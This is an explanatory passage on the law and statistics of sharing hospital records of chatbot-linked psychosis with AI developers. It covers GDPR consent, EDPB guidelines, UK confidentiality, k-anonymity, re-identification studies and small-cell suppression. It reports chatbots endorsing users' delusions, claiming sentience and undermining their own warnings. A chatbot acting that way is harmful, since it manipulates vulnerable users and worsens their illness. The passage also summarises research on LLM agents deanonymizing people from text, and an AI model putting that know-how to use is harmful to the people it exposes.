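A commercial developer can rely on Anna's explicit consent, which satisfies both articles. She must give it freely and for a stated purpose, and she can withdraw it at any time. If she withdraws it, the developer must stop using her record and usually delete it, with an exception for research that deletion would seriously impair. In Dayton, she would probably have no right to deletion.

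Anna's illness is an obstacle to consent here too. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, issued a consultation draft in April, *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026). The draft advises researchers not to rely on consent when a mental or physical condition severely affects a patient's capacity to give it. Being a patient does not in itself prevent someone from consenting, so the hospital could, as in Ohio, wait until Anna has recovered or see whether national law lets a relative consent for her.

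The draft accepts "broad consent" to an area of research when researchers don't yet know exactly which studies they will do, provided they add safeguards. Anna could therefore agree to research on chatbots and psychosis in general. But if the developer also wanted to use her record to adjust its product, it would need her separate consent for that purpose.

### Public health, emergencies and research

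The public health exception and the public-interest basis in Article 6 apply only where EU or national law provides for the particular use of data and sets safeguards. The EDPB notes that private organisations can rely on the public-interest basis if the law in question covers them, so a developer could too. But no law requires hospitals to report harm from chatbots. The incident duties in the EU AI Act fall on the companies that supply AI systems and the organisations that deploy them, and the hospital did not deploy the chatbot that Anna used at home.

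Another exception allows a hospital to disclose health data to protect someone's life when the patient is physically or legally incapable of consenting. It might cover a call to the developer while Anna was missing and suicidal, but not a report written after she was safe.

The research exception is more promising. It also needs a law behind it, but many countries already have one, and the EDPB lists examples from Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Iceland and Italy. Germany's federal law, for instance, allows research on health data without consent if the research is necessary and the researcher's interests substantially outweigh the patient's. Under Article 6, a company can rely on its legitimate interest as the legal basis, and the EDPB accepts that genuine research, even when commercial, often weighs heavily in the company's favour.

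The developer must still show that its work is scientific research. The EDPB's draft gives six factors:

- a systematic method
- ethical standards
- results that others can check
- independent and qualified researchers
- the aim of adding to society's knowledge and wellbeing
- the potential to contribute something new

Work that meets all six criteria is presumed to be research, and a company whose work misses some has to justify calling it research. In one of the EDPB's examples, an AI start-up's work qualifies because it studies bias in generative models with a university, submits to ethics board review and publishes a peer-reviewed paper. A retailer's analysis of its customers' purchases to plan its marketing would not qualify.

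A developer that studied hospital records with a university to find early warning signs of psychosis, and published the results, would be much like the start-up. If it used the same records privately to tune its flagging system, it would be closer to the retailer, although it could argue that safer chatbots benefit society. Publishing first is probably the practical answer, because the draft does not rule out commercial use of research results. The product team could then use the published warning signs without seeing the records.

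Even then, the researchers should work with anonymous or pseudonymised data unless they strictly need to know who the patients are. If the developer wants to take personal data to the United States, the hospital also needs one of the GDPR's mechanisms for transfers abroad, such as standard contractual clauses.

### How Denmark approved the chatbot study

National law can also determine when researchers may use patient records without consent. For example, the legal office of the Central Denmark Region approved the Danish study that found 38 patients with apparent harm from chatbots, and waived the requirement for patient consent under section 46 of the Danish Health Care Act. That section lets a region release patient records to a researcher for a specific project of significant interest to society, on conditions the region sets. The study did not need ethics committee approval because Denmark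 exempts studies based solely on health records.

The researchers' permission was narrow. They said Danish law prevents them from sharing the data, and they were not allowed to describe patients' exact symptoms because someone might recognise the patients. OpenAI can therefore read how many patients had worsened delusions, but not what the delusions were about or how the chatbot was involved.

No developer took part in the study. Aarhus University lists no external funding for it and names only Aarhus University Hospital as a collaborator. A developer with further questions would have to get its own project approved or persuade the researchers to return to the notes. Section 48 of the same act limits later use of such records to science and statistics, so an approved project would not let the developer use them in its product. The Danish Data Protection Agency must also authorise any release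 of research data for processing outside the GDPR's territorial scope.

### Coded data and the *EDPS v SRB* judgment

The GDPR covers only personal data, meaning information about a person whom someone can identify, so hospitals could avoid most of these conditions by sending anonymous data. Until September 2025, it was disputed whether the code 7F3K made Anna anonymous to a recipient without the key.

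The dispute came from the failure of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular, in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It replaced the commenters' names with codes and sent some of the comments to the accountancy firm Deloitte, which did not have the key. Several people complained that the SRB had not told them it would share comments with Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, agreed with them, but a lower EU court annulled its decision. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, then overturned the lower court's ruling in its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025).

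The law firm Clifford Chance explains in *Pseudonymized data after EDPS v SRB* (2025) that, under the judgment, coded data can stop being personal data for a recipient who cannot identify anyone by means "reasonably likely" to be used. But the organisation that collected the data must inform people about who will receive their data, and this duty depends on whether the organisation itself can identify them. A hospital that keeps the key to the code would therefore still have to tell its patients, even if the recipient could never identify them.

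Deloitte had nothing to compare the comments with, but a chatbot developer has Anna's email address, perhaps her payment details, and four months of messages. If the hospital sent the developer "Patient 7F3K, aged 34; Aarhus; admitted 14 March 2026; psychosis", the developer could search for accounts near Aarhus whose users wrote about strange beliefs and stopped writing in mid-March. The entry is therefore very probably personal data for the developer, although it might be anonymous to a university with no chat logs.

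The developer could promise in a contract not to try to identify patients. In the United States, such a promise makes it lawful to share a limited data set. But the July 2026 draft of the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* states that a ban in a contract does not count as a ban by law. A contract can support technical barriers, but the parties may revise or ignore it. The draft also warns against assuming that a company with no motive to identify people won't do so, since motives change and identification can happen by accident. Keeping the developer's research team away from user accounts would help, but the company would still hold both the accounts and the patient data.

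Using the university as a go-between doesn't solve this. In an EDPB example, a hospital sends coded patient records to an independent research institute, which should judge from its own position whether the data are personal. But if the institute is reasonably likely to pass the records to someone who may be able to identify the patients, the records become personal data for the institute too. Hiring the developer to analyse the data on the hospital's behalf wouldn't help either, because the records would then be personal data for both of them if the hospital could identify Anna.

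### Three tests for anonymous data

The same draft sets out three tests of whether data are anonymous. Anna's coded entry fails all of them in the developer's hands.

The first, No Record Isolation, requires that no combination of details in the data belong to only one person. For example, probably only one 34-year-old was admitted in Aarhus with psychosis on 14 March. Leaving out the day and the town would help, but each added detail makes a record more likely to be unique, and a useful account of a psychosis has many details.

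Data pass the No Linkage test if nobody can connect a record with information about the same person elsewhere. They are likely to pass if the information is recorded nowhere else and doesn't correlate with other records, as with measurements of a temporary physiological state in many patients. Evidence of harm from chatbots is likely to fail because the chat log and the hospital record describe the same events, which is also why the evidence interests the developer.

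Data pass the third test, No Inference, if nobody can draw a "specific and meaningful" conclusion about a person from them. A conclusion is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. It is meaningful if using it could affect that person's rights or interests and it depends on the data rather than on general knowledge. The EDPB suggests a way to check whether a conclusion depends on the data. Let *D* be the original records, *D′* the same records without Anna's, and *A* the process that anonymises them. If someone can reach the same conclusion about Anna from *A(D′)* as from *A(D)*, it does not come from her record.

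A developer can still learn most of what it wants to under this test. Suppose the anonymised data suggest that users who stop sleeping and write all night are at higher risk of psychosis. The developer could apply that finding to a new user without breaching the test, because the finding is about people in general. The draft gives the similar example of a bank learning from old loans which new applicants are likely to default.

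Data that pass all three tests can safely be treated as anonymous. If they fail one, the hospital must investigate further whether anyone could identify a patient. The chance of identification must be insignificant, though not necessarily zero, for every person in the dataset. If 13 of 14 patients had an insignificant chance of being identified but the fourteenth had a history that made her recognizable, the hospital would have to treat the whole file as personal data unless it handled her record separately.

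The European and British test for anonymous data is stricter than the American list of 18 identifiers. "Woman aged 34; Denmark; admitted in 2026; psychosis after heavy chatbot use" could pass the American test and still be personal data for a developer that can compare it with millions of accounts. A count of 14 patients is much safer, though someone could still identify individuals by combining counts. Anonymising data is itself a use of personal data, so the hospital needs legal grounds for that step too.

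The European Data Protection Board's guidelines on anonymisation are still a draft. The public could comment on them until 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The guidelines will update a 2014 opinion, and hospitals that assessed a dataset under that opinion do not have to reassess it.

The legal definition of personal data has not changed either, though the European Commission tried to change it in November 2025 with the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. One would have amended the GDPR so that information is not personal for an organisation that cannot identify the person, even if a later recipient could. This would have helped the university in the middle, but not a developer that could identify Anna from her account.

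The two data protection bodies, the EDPB and EDPS (2026), urged lawmakers to reject the proposed change to the definition of personal data because it would "significantly narrow" the concept. The EU's governments agreed their own position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they kept the existing definition and added standards for pseudonymisation. Negotiations on the final text can begin once the European Parliament has agreed its position. Marina Kaljurand, one of the members drafting that position, also opposes changing the definition, according to Tar's *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker* (2026).

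### The European Health Data Space

From March 2029, developers should have a more standard way to request hospital data. The European Health Data Space, a regulation in force since March 2025, will require hospitals to make records available for research and certain other purposes. Each country must have a health data access body, a public office that decides on applications, including those from companies.

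Suppose a developer wants to study first episodes of psychosis at several Danish hospitals. It tells the access body which data it needs, why it needs them and how it will protect them. The body normally has three months to decide, and can take three more. If it grants a permit, it collects the records from the hospitals and puts them in a secure processing environment, a closed computer system where the developer's researchers can work but from which they can take only anonymous results. The data they work with are also anonymous, unless they have shown that they need pseudonymised records. A developer that wants only a few figures can request statistics instead.

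The permitted purposes include health research that contributes to public health or to the quality and safety of care, with the aim of benefiting patients or other users. The regulation expressly includes developing products and training and testing algorithms. It appears to allow companies more than the EDPB's six factors do. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot would have to argue that protecting users from psychosis contributes to public health. That seems reasonable, but no access body has yet had to rule on it. Only public bodies can use the separate purposes of public health monitoring, policymaking and official statistics.

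Even with a permit, nobody may use the data for marketing, for decisions that harm people (such as charging them more for insurance), or for developing products that endanger health or create addiction. A developer could look for replies that deepen delusions in order to prevent them, but not for replies that keep vulnerable users talking longer.

Patients can opt out at any time without giving a reason, and can reverse that choice later. Countries may allow exceptions for some important public purposes, but only when a public body or an organisation with a public task applies for the data. Opt-outs could bias studies of psychosis, since people with paranoid delusions may be especially unwilling to have their records in a national system.

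The regulation also forbids users of the data to re-identify patients, so a developer could not use a permit to find Anna's account. The EDPB gives more weight to a legal ban than to a promise in a contract, and the closed system adds a technical barrier. The rules will apply to most hospital records from 26 March 2029, and to genetic data and some other categories from March 2031.

### Confidentiality in Britain

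The United Kingdom kept an amended version of the GDPR when it left the EU but is outside the European Health Data Space. If Anna lived in Leeds, the hospital and the developer would again need a basis under Article 6 and an exception under Article 9. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 confirms that commercial research can count as scientific research.

The hospital must also observe the common-law duty of confidentiality, which judges developed. A doctor who learns something from a patient in confidence may pass it on only if the patient agrees, if the law requires or permits it, or if the public interest in disclosure is strong enough. A hospital can comply with the GDPR and still breach this duty. The duty also continues after the patient's death, whereas the GDPR protects only the living.

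Patients implicitly agree that the people treating them may see their records. This implied consent does not cover a company that wants to improve its chatbot. The limits of implied consent were central to the dispute over the Royal Free hospital's sharing of records with DeepMind. The simplest way to allow disclosure to the developer is to get Anna's explicit agreement.

A hospital would find it harder to rely on the public interest. In *W v Egdell* (1990), a psychiatrist believed that a patient who had killed several people was still dangerous, and sent the authorities a report on the patient. The Court of Appeal sided with the psychiatrist. A hospital could argue that Anna's case reveals a danger to other users of the chatbot, but this argument would rarely justify sending her name or email address, because the hospital could usually warn the developer without identifying her.

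In England and Wales, regulations under section 251 of the National Health Service Act 2006 allow the duty of confidentiality to be set aside. Confidential patient information can then be used without consent for medical purposes, including medical research, when the work would improve care or serve the public interest. The applicant must show that it could not practicably ask patients for consent or use anonymous information. An independent panel, the Confidentiality Advisory Group, examines each application. The Health Research Authority then decides on research applications, and the health secretary on all others.

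A developer could apply jointly with a university for approval to search many records for chatbot cases, but adjusting a commercial product would probably not count as a medical purpose. Approval normally excludes patients who have registered a national opt-out from the use of their data for research and planning. It lifts only the duty of confidentiality, so the GDPR still applies, and a hospital that has doubts about the project can refuse to take part.

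The hospital does not need this approval to send anonymous data. In the *Source Informatics* case (1999), a company wanted to collect prescription data from pharmacists, without the patients' names, and sell the results to drug manufacturers. The Department of Health considered this a breach of confidence. The Court of Appeal disagreed because the arrangement concealed the patients' identities, and the company's plan to profit from the data did not matter.

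## Removing identifying details, and why rare cases stay recognisable

A hospital that removes enough detail from Anna Keller's record can usually send it to a developer without her signed permission, whether she lives in Dayton, Aarhus or Leeds. How much the hospital has to remove depends on who will read the record and what they already know. In Dayton, the hospital can choose between two deidentification methods, which HHS explains in its guidance.

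The first method, called Safe Harbor, is a list. The hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier that belong to the patient or to her relatives, employer or household:

- names
- places smaller than a state, except the first three digits of the zip code if more than 20,000 people share them
- dates more exact than a year, and ages over 89
- telephone numbers, fax numbers, email addresses, web addresses and IP addresses
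- Social Security, medical record, health plan, account and licence numbers
- vehicle and device identifiers
- fingerprints and other biometric identifiers, and full-face photographs
- any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code

The hospital has to remove these details wherever they occur, including in the middle of a doctor's notes. It must also have no actual knowledge that someone could identify the patient from what is left. HHS gives the example of a woman who gave birth to an unusually large number of babies at once, where the hospital knew the birth had been in the news.

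In another of its examples, the recipient has told the hospital that it can identify patients. A chatbot developer may be in a similar position. A hospital doesn't acquire actual knowledge just by reading studies of re-identification, and HHS does not expect it to assume that every recipient has the skills to re-identify patients. But if the developer says that it could match the cases to its chat logs, the hospital can no longer rely on the list method when sharing them with that developer.

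The second method is expert determination. Someone experienced in statistical methods for disguising data must find, and document, that the risk of the expected recipient identifying a patient is very small, even if the recipient combines the data with other reasonably available information. HHS does not require the expert to have a particular degree and sets no numerical threshold for "very small". Some experts put a time limit on their approval because technology and public information change. An expert can keep details that the list would remove, such as the month of admission, and make others less precise instead.

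According to HHS, linking a record to a name requires a record that stands out, a second source that names people, and a way to connect the two. Hardly anyone outside medicine has a list naming people who had delusions in March 2026, but a chatbot developer's logs come close to one. An expert might therefore approve releasing a file to a university but not to the developer.

### k-anonymity

Experts often use k-anonymity to measure how much a record stands out. They first pick out the quasi-identifiers, details such as age, sex and town that don't name a patient but that an outsider might know. A table is k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifiers belongs to at least *k* records. In this invented table, each of the five patients has a unique combination before the details are blurred.

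| Original details | Details after blurring | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, 31, Dayton | Woman, 30–39, Montgomery County | Psychosis after heavy chatbot use |
| Woman, 34, Dayton | Woman, 30–39, Montgomery County | Psychosis after heavy chatbot use |
| Woman, 38, Kettering | Woman, 30–39, Montgomery County | Psychosis after heavy chatbot use |
| Man, 52, Toledo | Man, 50–59, Lucas County | Depression |
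| Man, 57, Sylvania | Man, 50–59, Lucas County | Alcohol withdrawal |

With ages in ten-year bands and towns replaced by counties, the women form a group of three and the men a group of two. The smallest group determines *k*, so the table is 2-anonymous. (The list method would not allow counties, but an expert could.)

Suppose a neighbour knows that Anna is 34, lives in Dayton and is in this table. The neighbour can't tell which of the three rows is hers but still learns her diagnosis, because it is the same in all three. The men are better protected, since someone looking for the 52-year-old would not learn whether he had depression or alcohol withdrawal.

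A statistical remedy called l-diversity requires at least *l* different diagnoses in every group. It suits a general hospital file but can't help much with a file of patients whom a chatbot may have harmed. Everyone is in that file for the same reason, so a neighbour who knows that Anna is in it already knows what happened to her.

### How many patients would be alone in a file

The Danish study of chatbot harm searched the records of 53,974 patients, which is enough to show how quickly a large group thins out. Suppose that a file gave each patient's sex, age in years, municipality and month of admission. The Central Denmark Region has 19 municipalities, and the study covered roughly 33 months. Allowing for 80 possible ages, the number of combinations is

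$$2 \times 80 \times 19 \times 33 = 100{,}320$$

There are more combinations than patients, with about 0.54 patients for each. If *n* patients are spread evenly and at random over *M* combinations, the chance that a given patient shares hers with nobody is

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{M}\right)^{n-1}$$

which comes to about 58% here. So four ordinary facts, none of them medical, would single out more than half of the patients.

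The 58% figure assumes that patients are spread evenly, which they are not. Many live in Aarhus, and some ages are much more common than others, so the true share of unique patients would be lower. But people with unusual combinations of details are easier to identify than the average patient. An 85-year-old man from Samsø, an island municipality with a few thousand inhabitants, would almost certainly be the only patient of his age and sex from there.

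Blurring the four facts helps a lot, as long as the file includes all 53,974 patients. The last column of the next table shows the same calculation for a file with only the 38 patients whose notes suggested harm from a chatbot.

| Details kept | Combinations | Patients per combination, out of 53,974 | Share of the 38 who would be alone in their own file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, age in years, municipality, month | 100,320 | 0.54 | Nearly 100% |
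| Sex, ten-year age band, municipality, quarter | 3,344 | 16 | 99% |
| Sex, age in years, calendar year | 640 | 84 | 94% |
| Sex, ten-year age band, calendar year | 64 | 843 | 56% |
| Sex, ten-year age band | 16 | 3,373 | 9% |

The third row gives about as much detail as the American list would allow if the region were a state. A stranger who knew only that a man of 52 had been a psychiatric patient in 2024 would have about 84 patients to choose from, and couldn't tell whether he was one of the 38. His sister, who knows that he got into trouble with ChatGPT, would have only the 38 to choose from, and he is very probably the only man of 52 among them admitted that year. She could then read everything else in the file about him. Even if the file gave only sex and age band, three or four of the 38 would share theirs with no other patient in the group. The developer may be in a similar position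 to the sister, because it can see which of its users seemed to be in trouble.

Follow-up questions make this worse. *K-anonymity decay in multi-turn clinical large language model conversations* (Weatherhead, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) simulated doctors who describe a patient to a chatbot one detail at a time and leave out everything on the American list. The study took 5,000 patients from a synthetic population of 133,262 and counted how many people still matched after each detail. By the end, 79.9% of the patients matched fewer than five people, and 64.6% matched only themselves. It took a median of seven details to get below five people, or four when the rarest details came first. The patients were synthetic, and narrowing a search to a few people does not by itself identify the patient. But a developer that kept asking a hospital about patient 7F3K would narrow down who the patient could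 be in the same way, even if each answer was harmless by itself.

### What re-identification tests have found

A patient whose record is unique in a file may still never be identified, and the older tests on health data were mostly reassuring. In 2012, *De-identification Methods for Open Health Data* reported simulated attacks on the insurance claims of 113,000 patients. After the researchers had blurred the data, one attack could correctly re-identify 0.84% of the patients, and another, using California's voter list, could identify an expected 0.0005%. In *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, Ford, Pillinger and colleagues (2025) summarise a review that found only six published attacks on health data. Only one of the six targeted data de-identified to a recognised standard, and it re-identified 0.013% of records. None of the six involved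 clinical notes.

Those attacks used columns of numbers and codes. Two studies from February 2026 tested how much difference it makes that language models can analyse prose.

In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a standard redaction program over 222,949 notes on 170,283 patients at a New York hospital. They then trained a language model to guess six facts about each patient from the remaining text, including sex, borough, the month of the note and whether the patient lived in a richer or poorer area. The model got the patient's sex right more than 99.7% of the time. For borough, it scored 78% from the redacted notes and 83% from the originals, on a scale where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect, so redaction had removed little of the information that revealed the borough. Predictions of borough from the diagnosis alone scored 59%.

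The researchers then used the guesses to pick patients out of a list. Their best chance of choosing the right person was 0.34%, or about one in 300, compared with 0.0091% for always guessing the most common answer. They assumed that an intruder would have the complete list of patients, which few would. But the model they used was BERT, which dates from 2018 and is very small by current standards, and they chose at random among the patients who fitted the guesses, whereas a real intruder would look for further clues.

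*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on text people had written online. The researchers took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose identities they knew, removed identifying details from summaries of their posts, and gave the summaries to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 users (67%) and named the wrong person for 25. Each attempt cost one to four dollars. These users were easy targets because they had all linked their real names to their accounts and presumably weren't trying to hide. A harder test used partly redacted interviews, published by Anthropic, in which scientists described how they use AI. The agent appeared to identify nine of the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, but these matches are uncertain because the researchers had to judge them by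 hand.

Lermen and colleagues also matched one collection of texts to another, which is closer to what a developer could do with hospital notes and chat logs. Their system, set so that 99% of its matches were right, linked 45.1% of the Hacker News users they tested to their LinkedIn profiles, compared with 0.1% for an older method. On a harder task, matching Reddit users across film forums, the new system matched only 2.8%. Neither team matched medical notes to chat logs, and these results vary too much to predict well how that would go. I expect a note that describes an unusual delusion to be among the easier texts to match.

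Ford and colleagues are much less worried. They conclude that the risk from redacted notes is very low when researchers can only read them inside a secure system, where they can't bring in other data. They know of no patient in the UK who has been identified or harmed through shared health data. One of them works for Akrivia Health, which runs such a system and which the article describes as an example of good practice. But the argument is sound in itself, because an intruder would have to get into the system, find a name that redaction had missed, and recognise it as real.

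This reasoning doesn't carry over to a hospital that sends notes to a developer's own computers, because the developer already has access to the notes and to the other data. The reasoning also deals mainly with names that were missed when the notes were de-identified. Ford and colleagues accept that notes can contain one-off facts that reveal a patient, such as living on the 14th floor of a council block with a broken lift. They point out that nobody can calculate the risk from such facts in advance, because nobody knows which ones a note contains until someone reads it.

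### When other people already know the story

Accounts of harm from chatbots contain many one-off facts like Anna's water supply, and often the story is public as well. Families write obituaries, and lawyers file complaints that anyone can read. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) reports that two legal groups brought seven lawsuits against OpenAI in November 2025, with allegations that included delusions and suicide.

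Moore and colleagues faced this problem when they studied the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Some of the logs came through the Human Line Project, which removed identifiers first. But some of the 19 had also given their logs to journalists and appeared in prominent news stories, so removing their names would do little to keep them anonymous.

A Canadian court dealt with a similar problem in *Gordon v Canada (Health)* (2008). Health Canada kept a database of more than 180,000 reports of suspected adverse drug reactions, going back to 1965. Mike Gordon, a producer at the broadcaster CBC, asked for a copy. The department released most of the fields, including age, sex and outcome, but withheld the province that each report came from, and Gordon sued to get it. Justice Gibson's judgment sets out what effect releasing the province would have had.

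A statistician from Statistics Canada counted the reports that had a unique combination of year, outcome, sex and age. Adding the province raised the number by more than 16,000. Some provinces and territories were so small that location alone nearly identified the patient: in 2005, Prince Edward Island sent 13 reports, Yukon five and the Northwest Territories three. A Health Canada official compared the database with online obituaries and found it relatively easy to identify people once he knew the province.

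In 2003, CBC journalists had already used the database and obituaries to find the family of a 26-year-old who had died, without knowing the province recorded in the database. They approached the family to ask about a possible connection between her death and her medication. In their report, they acknowledged some doubt about whether she was the person in the database. Knowing the province would probably have resolved it.

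Gibson held that information is about an identifiable individual if there is a "serious possibility" that someone could identify the person from it, alone or combined with other available information. He found that the province field met this test, and dismissed the case. Gordon's lawyer reasonably complained that the government put forward none of its three witnesses as an expert, but Gordon offered no evidence against theirs. The journalists were investigating whether a drug had killed someone, which is the sort of question the database existed to help answer. A hospital that sends cases to a developer faces the same difficulty, because the person best able to investigate the harm is often the person best able to identify the patient.

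### The motivated intruder test

*How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), asks organisations to imagine a "motivated intruder" who wants to identify someone in the data. The intruder is reasonably competent, can use the internet, libraries and public records, and will question people who may know more. The ICO's examples are journalists, as in the CBC case, estranged partners and stalkers, and it lists press archives, social media and AI chatbots among their likely sources. If such a person would probably succeed, the data are not anonymous. The ICO is reviewing this guidance because of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

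A hospital can carry out the test by asking someone who wasn't involved in the case to try to identify the patient from the disguised record. A stranger probably couldn't identify Anna from "Woman aged 34; Ohio; admitted in 2026; psychosis after heavy chatbot use", but her head teacher, who knows she was away for most of the spring, might guess. The ICO does not count an educated guess as identification, even if it is correct, because the intruder needs a degree of certainty. The head teacher would have that certainty if the record mentioned the water supply.

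A record can become identifiable after the hospital has sent it. The ICO describes a public authority that answered a yearly request for statistics about a programme three times and refused the fourth. By then the programme had fewer participants, and press coverage of a high-profile event had given people a reason to look for them. If Anna sued the developer next year, her record might fail the test it passes today.

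The test is limited because a tester who fails in an afternoon hasn't shown that a more persistent one would fail, and a tester from the hospital cannot search the developer's logs. The ICO says organisations should consider intruders who already have permission to see the data, and stronger intruders when the data are valuable. Before sending records to a developer, the hospital should therefore consider whether someone with the chat logs could identify the patients, and it may have to ask the developer to check.

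### A published case from San Francisco

Doctors have long shared rare cases by publishing them. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a woman treated at the University of California, San Francisco, who came to believe that she was in contact with a dead relative through a chatbot. She had no history of psychosis, but she had been sleeping very little and was taking a prescribed stimulant. The paper quotes her chat logs, in which the chatbot warned her that it could not replace her relative and then told her about "digital resurrection tools". She recovered in hospital, fell ill again three months later, and recovered again.

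A developer can learn far more from this article than from a table entry. It names the model, GPT-4o, and reports that the patient had switched to GPT-5 by the time she relapsed and found it harder to manipulate. An engineer could test whether newer models still give a sensible warning about the dead and then undermine it.

The article also gives her age, her type of work, and facts about her family. Case reports can alter details like these to protect a patient, and some changes, such as shifting her age by two years, would remove nothing the developer needs. But changing the dead relative to a former boyfriend would have sent engineers looking for a fault in how the chatbot talks about romance. Her work matters too, because she became deluded despite understanding how language models are built. Readers also need to know when an author has changed a detail, or they may rely on a false one.

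A sentence quoted from a chatbot is anonymous to most readers, but the developer may have the original conversation and could use the exact wording to find the user's account. Paraphrasing would prevent that, but it would also remove the wording that caused the harm.

If the patient gives informed consent, a case report can leave the facts unchanged. But it is hard to confine the case to the journal article she agreed to. López González's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* retold the same case for the general public on UCSF's website, where many more people might recognise the patient than in a psychiatric journal. A good consent form would therefore let the patient agree separately to sharing with the journal, the press and the developer. Showing her the draft would also help, because she knows better than her doctors which details she has told her friends.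 Her relatives appear in the story too, and she can't consent for them.

### What a developer loses with each kind of disguise

When a patient hasn't agreed to share the full account, the hospital can redact it, replace it with an invented conversation, or reduce it to entries on a form.

**Redaction** keeps the real text but removes the identifying details. The best programs find 97% to 99% of identifiers, according to Ford and colleagues. A program that catches 98% still has an 18% chance of missing at least one in a long note with ten identifiers. Programs can also do much worse on notes unlike those they were trained on. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites one that found 39% of the names in a set of nursing notes, while simpler dictionary-based tools found 97%. Some hospitals replace real names with invented ones instead of blanks, so that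 a reader can't tell a missed name from an invented one.

These measures don't settle whether to keep the mention of the water supply, which makes Anna recognisable. If the hospital removes it, the developer reads that the chatbot had chosen her for an unspecified task, and can't tell whether it was encouraging a harmless hobby or an attack on a pumping station. An engineer could still see from the order of events that she stopped sleeping before she stopped doubting. Hospitals that use language models for redaction should also check that the models haven't changed clinically relevant facts. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025) set out to measure this loss of clinical information.

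**Synthetic conversations** are invented exchanges that follow the pattern of a real one. Anna's conversation could be rewritten as one with a man who thinks he must redesign a railway. A developer can run the invented conversation against every new model to check that a known fault stays fixed, and can share it with other companies. It is a poor way to discover faults, though, because it includes only what its writer thought was important. An invented conversation of thirty messages also won't show how a model behaves after three months. The 19 people in the study by Moore and colleagues had exchanged 391,562 messages with chatbots, an average of more than 20,000 each. If the hospital uses a model trained on real notes to write the conversation, it also has to check the result for real patients' details, which such models sometimes repeat.

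**Structured summaries** replace the story with answers to fixed questions. Moore and colleagues drew up 28 codes for individual messages, such as whether the user shows delusional thinking or the chatbot misrepresents itself as sentient, and had a language model apply them to all the logs. Agreement between the model and human raters was moderate, about the same as agreement among the raters. In the coded logs, for example, conversations tended to go on much longer after the user or the chatbot had expressed romantic interest. A developer could investigate this pattern without reading anyone's conversation.

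A hospital could fill in a shorter form about each patient, recording which chatbot they used, how many weeks they used it heavily, whether it endorsed the delusion, whether sleep problems came first, and how the patient is now. The form should stay short because many answers together could single out one patient. Twenty-eight yes-or-no questions allow more than 268 million combinations of answers, and a developer that answered the same questions from its own logs might be able to find the patient's conversations.

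A developer that receives only a form will miss any fault that nobody thought to ask about. Moore and colleagues had to read the logs before they could write their codes, and they began with 53 codes before settling on 28. Somebody therefore has to read some patients' stories in full. It is probably sensible to get those stories from a few patients who have recovered and agreed to share them, use them to write the form, and ask everyone else only for the form.

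## Hiding small numbers in published counts

If the Dayton hospital decides that even a short form about each patient reveals too much, it can send the developer only aggregate data, such as counts of patients. But a reader can still learn something about one patient from a very small count. Suppose the hospital publishes this table of patients it treated in 2026 for apparent harm from chatbots. The numbers are invented.

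| Age | Delusions | Self-harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 6 | 7 | 13 |
| 30–39 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 40 and over | 7 | 5 | 12 |

Anna Keller, who is 34, is the only patient in the middle row. If her head teacher has heard that she went into hospital because of a chatbot, he can learn from the table that she had delusions and did not harm herself. A row with two patients has a similar problem. If the other patient in Anna's row had harmed herself, Anna could subtract herself from the counts and learn that the other woman, whom she may well have met on the ward, had done so.

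For these two reasons, the Government Analysis Function, a network of analysts in the British civil service, advises statisticians to treat counts of 1 and 2 as unsafe for all but the largest areas. It adds that a small number may prompt someone to look for the person counted. Patients may also recognise themselves and feel exposed, even if nobody else notices. Larger counts can also be unsafe. If the middle row showed eight patients with delusions and none with self-harm, the head teacher would learn just as much about Anna.

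### How small is too small

The usual protection is small-cell suppression, which means withholding counts below a set minimum. The Danish study of chatbot harm masked every count below 5. Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, is stricter. According to ResDAC's *CMS Cell Size Suppression Policy* (2024), researchers who use its data may publish zeros, but not counts from 1 to 10 or any other figures from which a reader could work out such a count.

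In England, NHS Digital's *Disclosure control methodology for Hospital Episode Statistics* masks local counts from 1 to 7, rounds other local counts to the nearest 5, and leaves national figures exact. The choice of rule would have greatly affected the Danish results.

| Rule | Delusions | Suicidality or self-harm | Eating disorders | Seven rarer categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish study (masks 1 to 4) | 11 | 6 | 5 | Masked |
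| Medicare (masks 1 to 10) | 11 | Masked | Masked | Masked |
| English hospital statistics (masks 1 to 7, rounds the rest) | 10 | Masked | Masked | Masked |

If a count is 2, the two patients could recognise each other, which justifies a minimum of 3. Higher minimums add a safety margin against readers who know several of the patients or have seen other tables, but the size of that margin is a matter of judgement. The rules differ even within the English health service. NHS Digital's *Mental Health Services Monthly Statistics, Performance May 2026* (2026) masks counts below 5 instead of below 8.

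These differences complicate work that uses figures from several countries. *Linking a European cohort of children born with congenital anomalies* describes a study that had to follow five sets of restrictions. Antwerp could release nothing about three or fewer cases, while Denmark and Wales withheld results on fewer than five people. England masked numbers below eight unless the analysis was national, and the northern Netherlands required rounding to the nearest 5. A developer that asked hospitals in these places the same question couldn't simply add their tables together.

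### What a reader can work out from the Danish table

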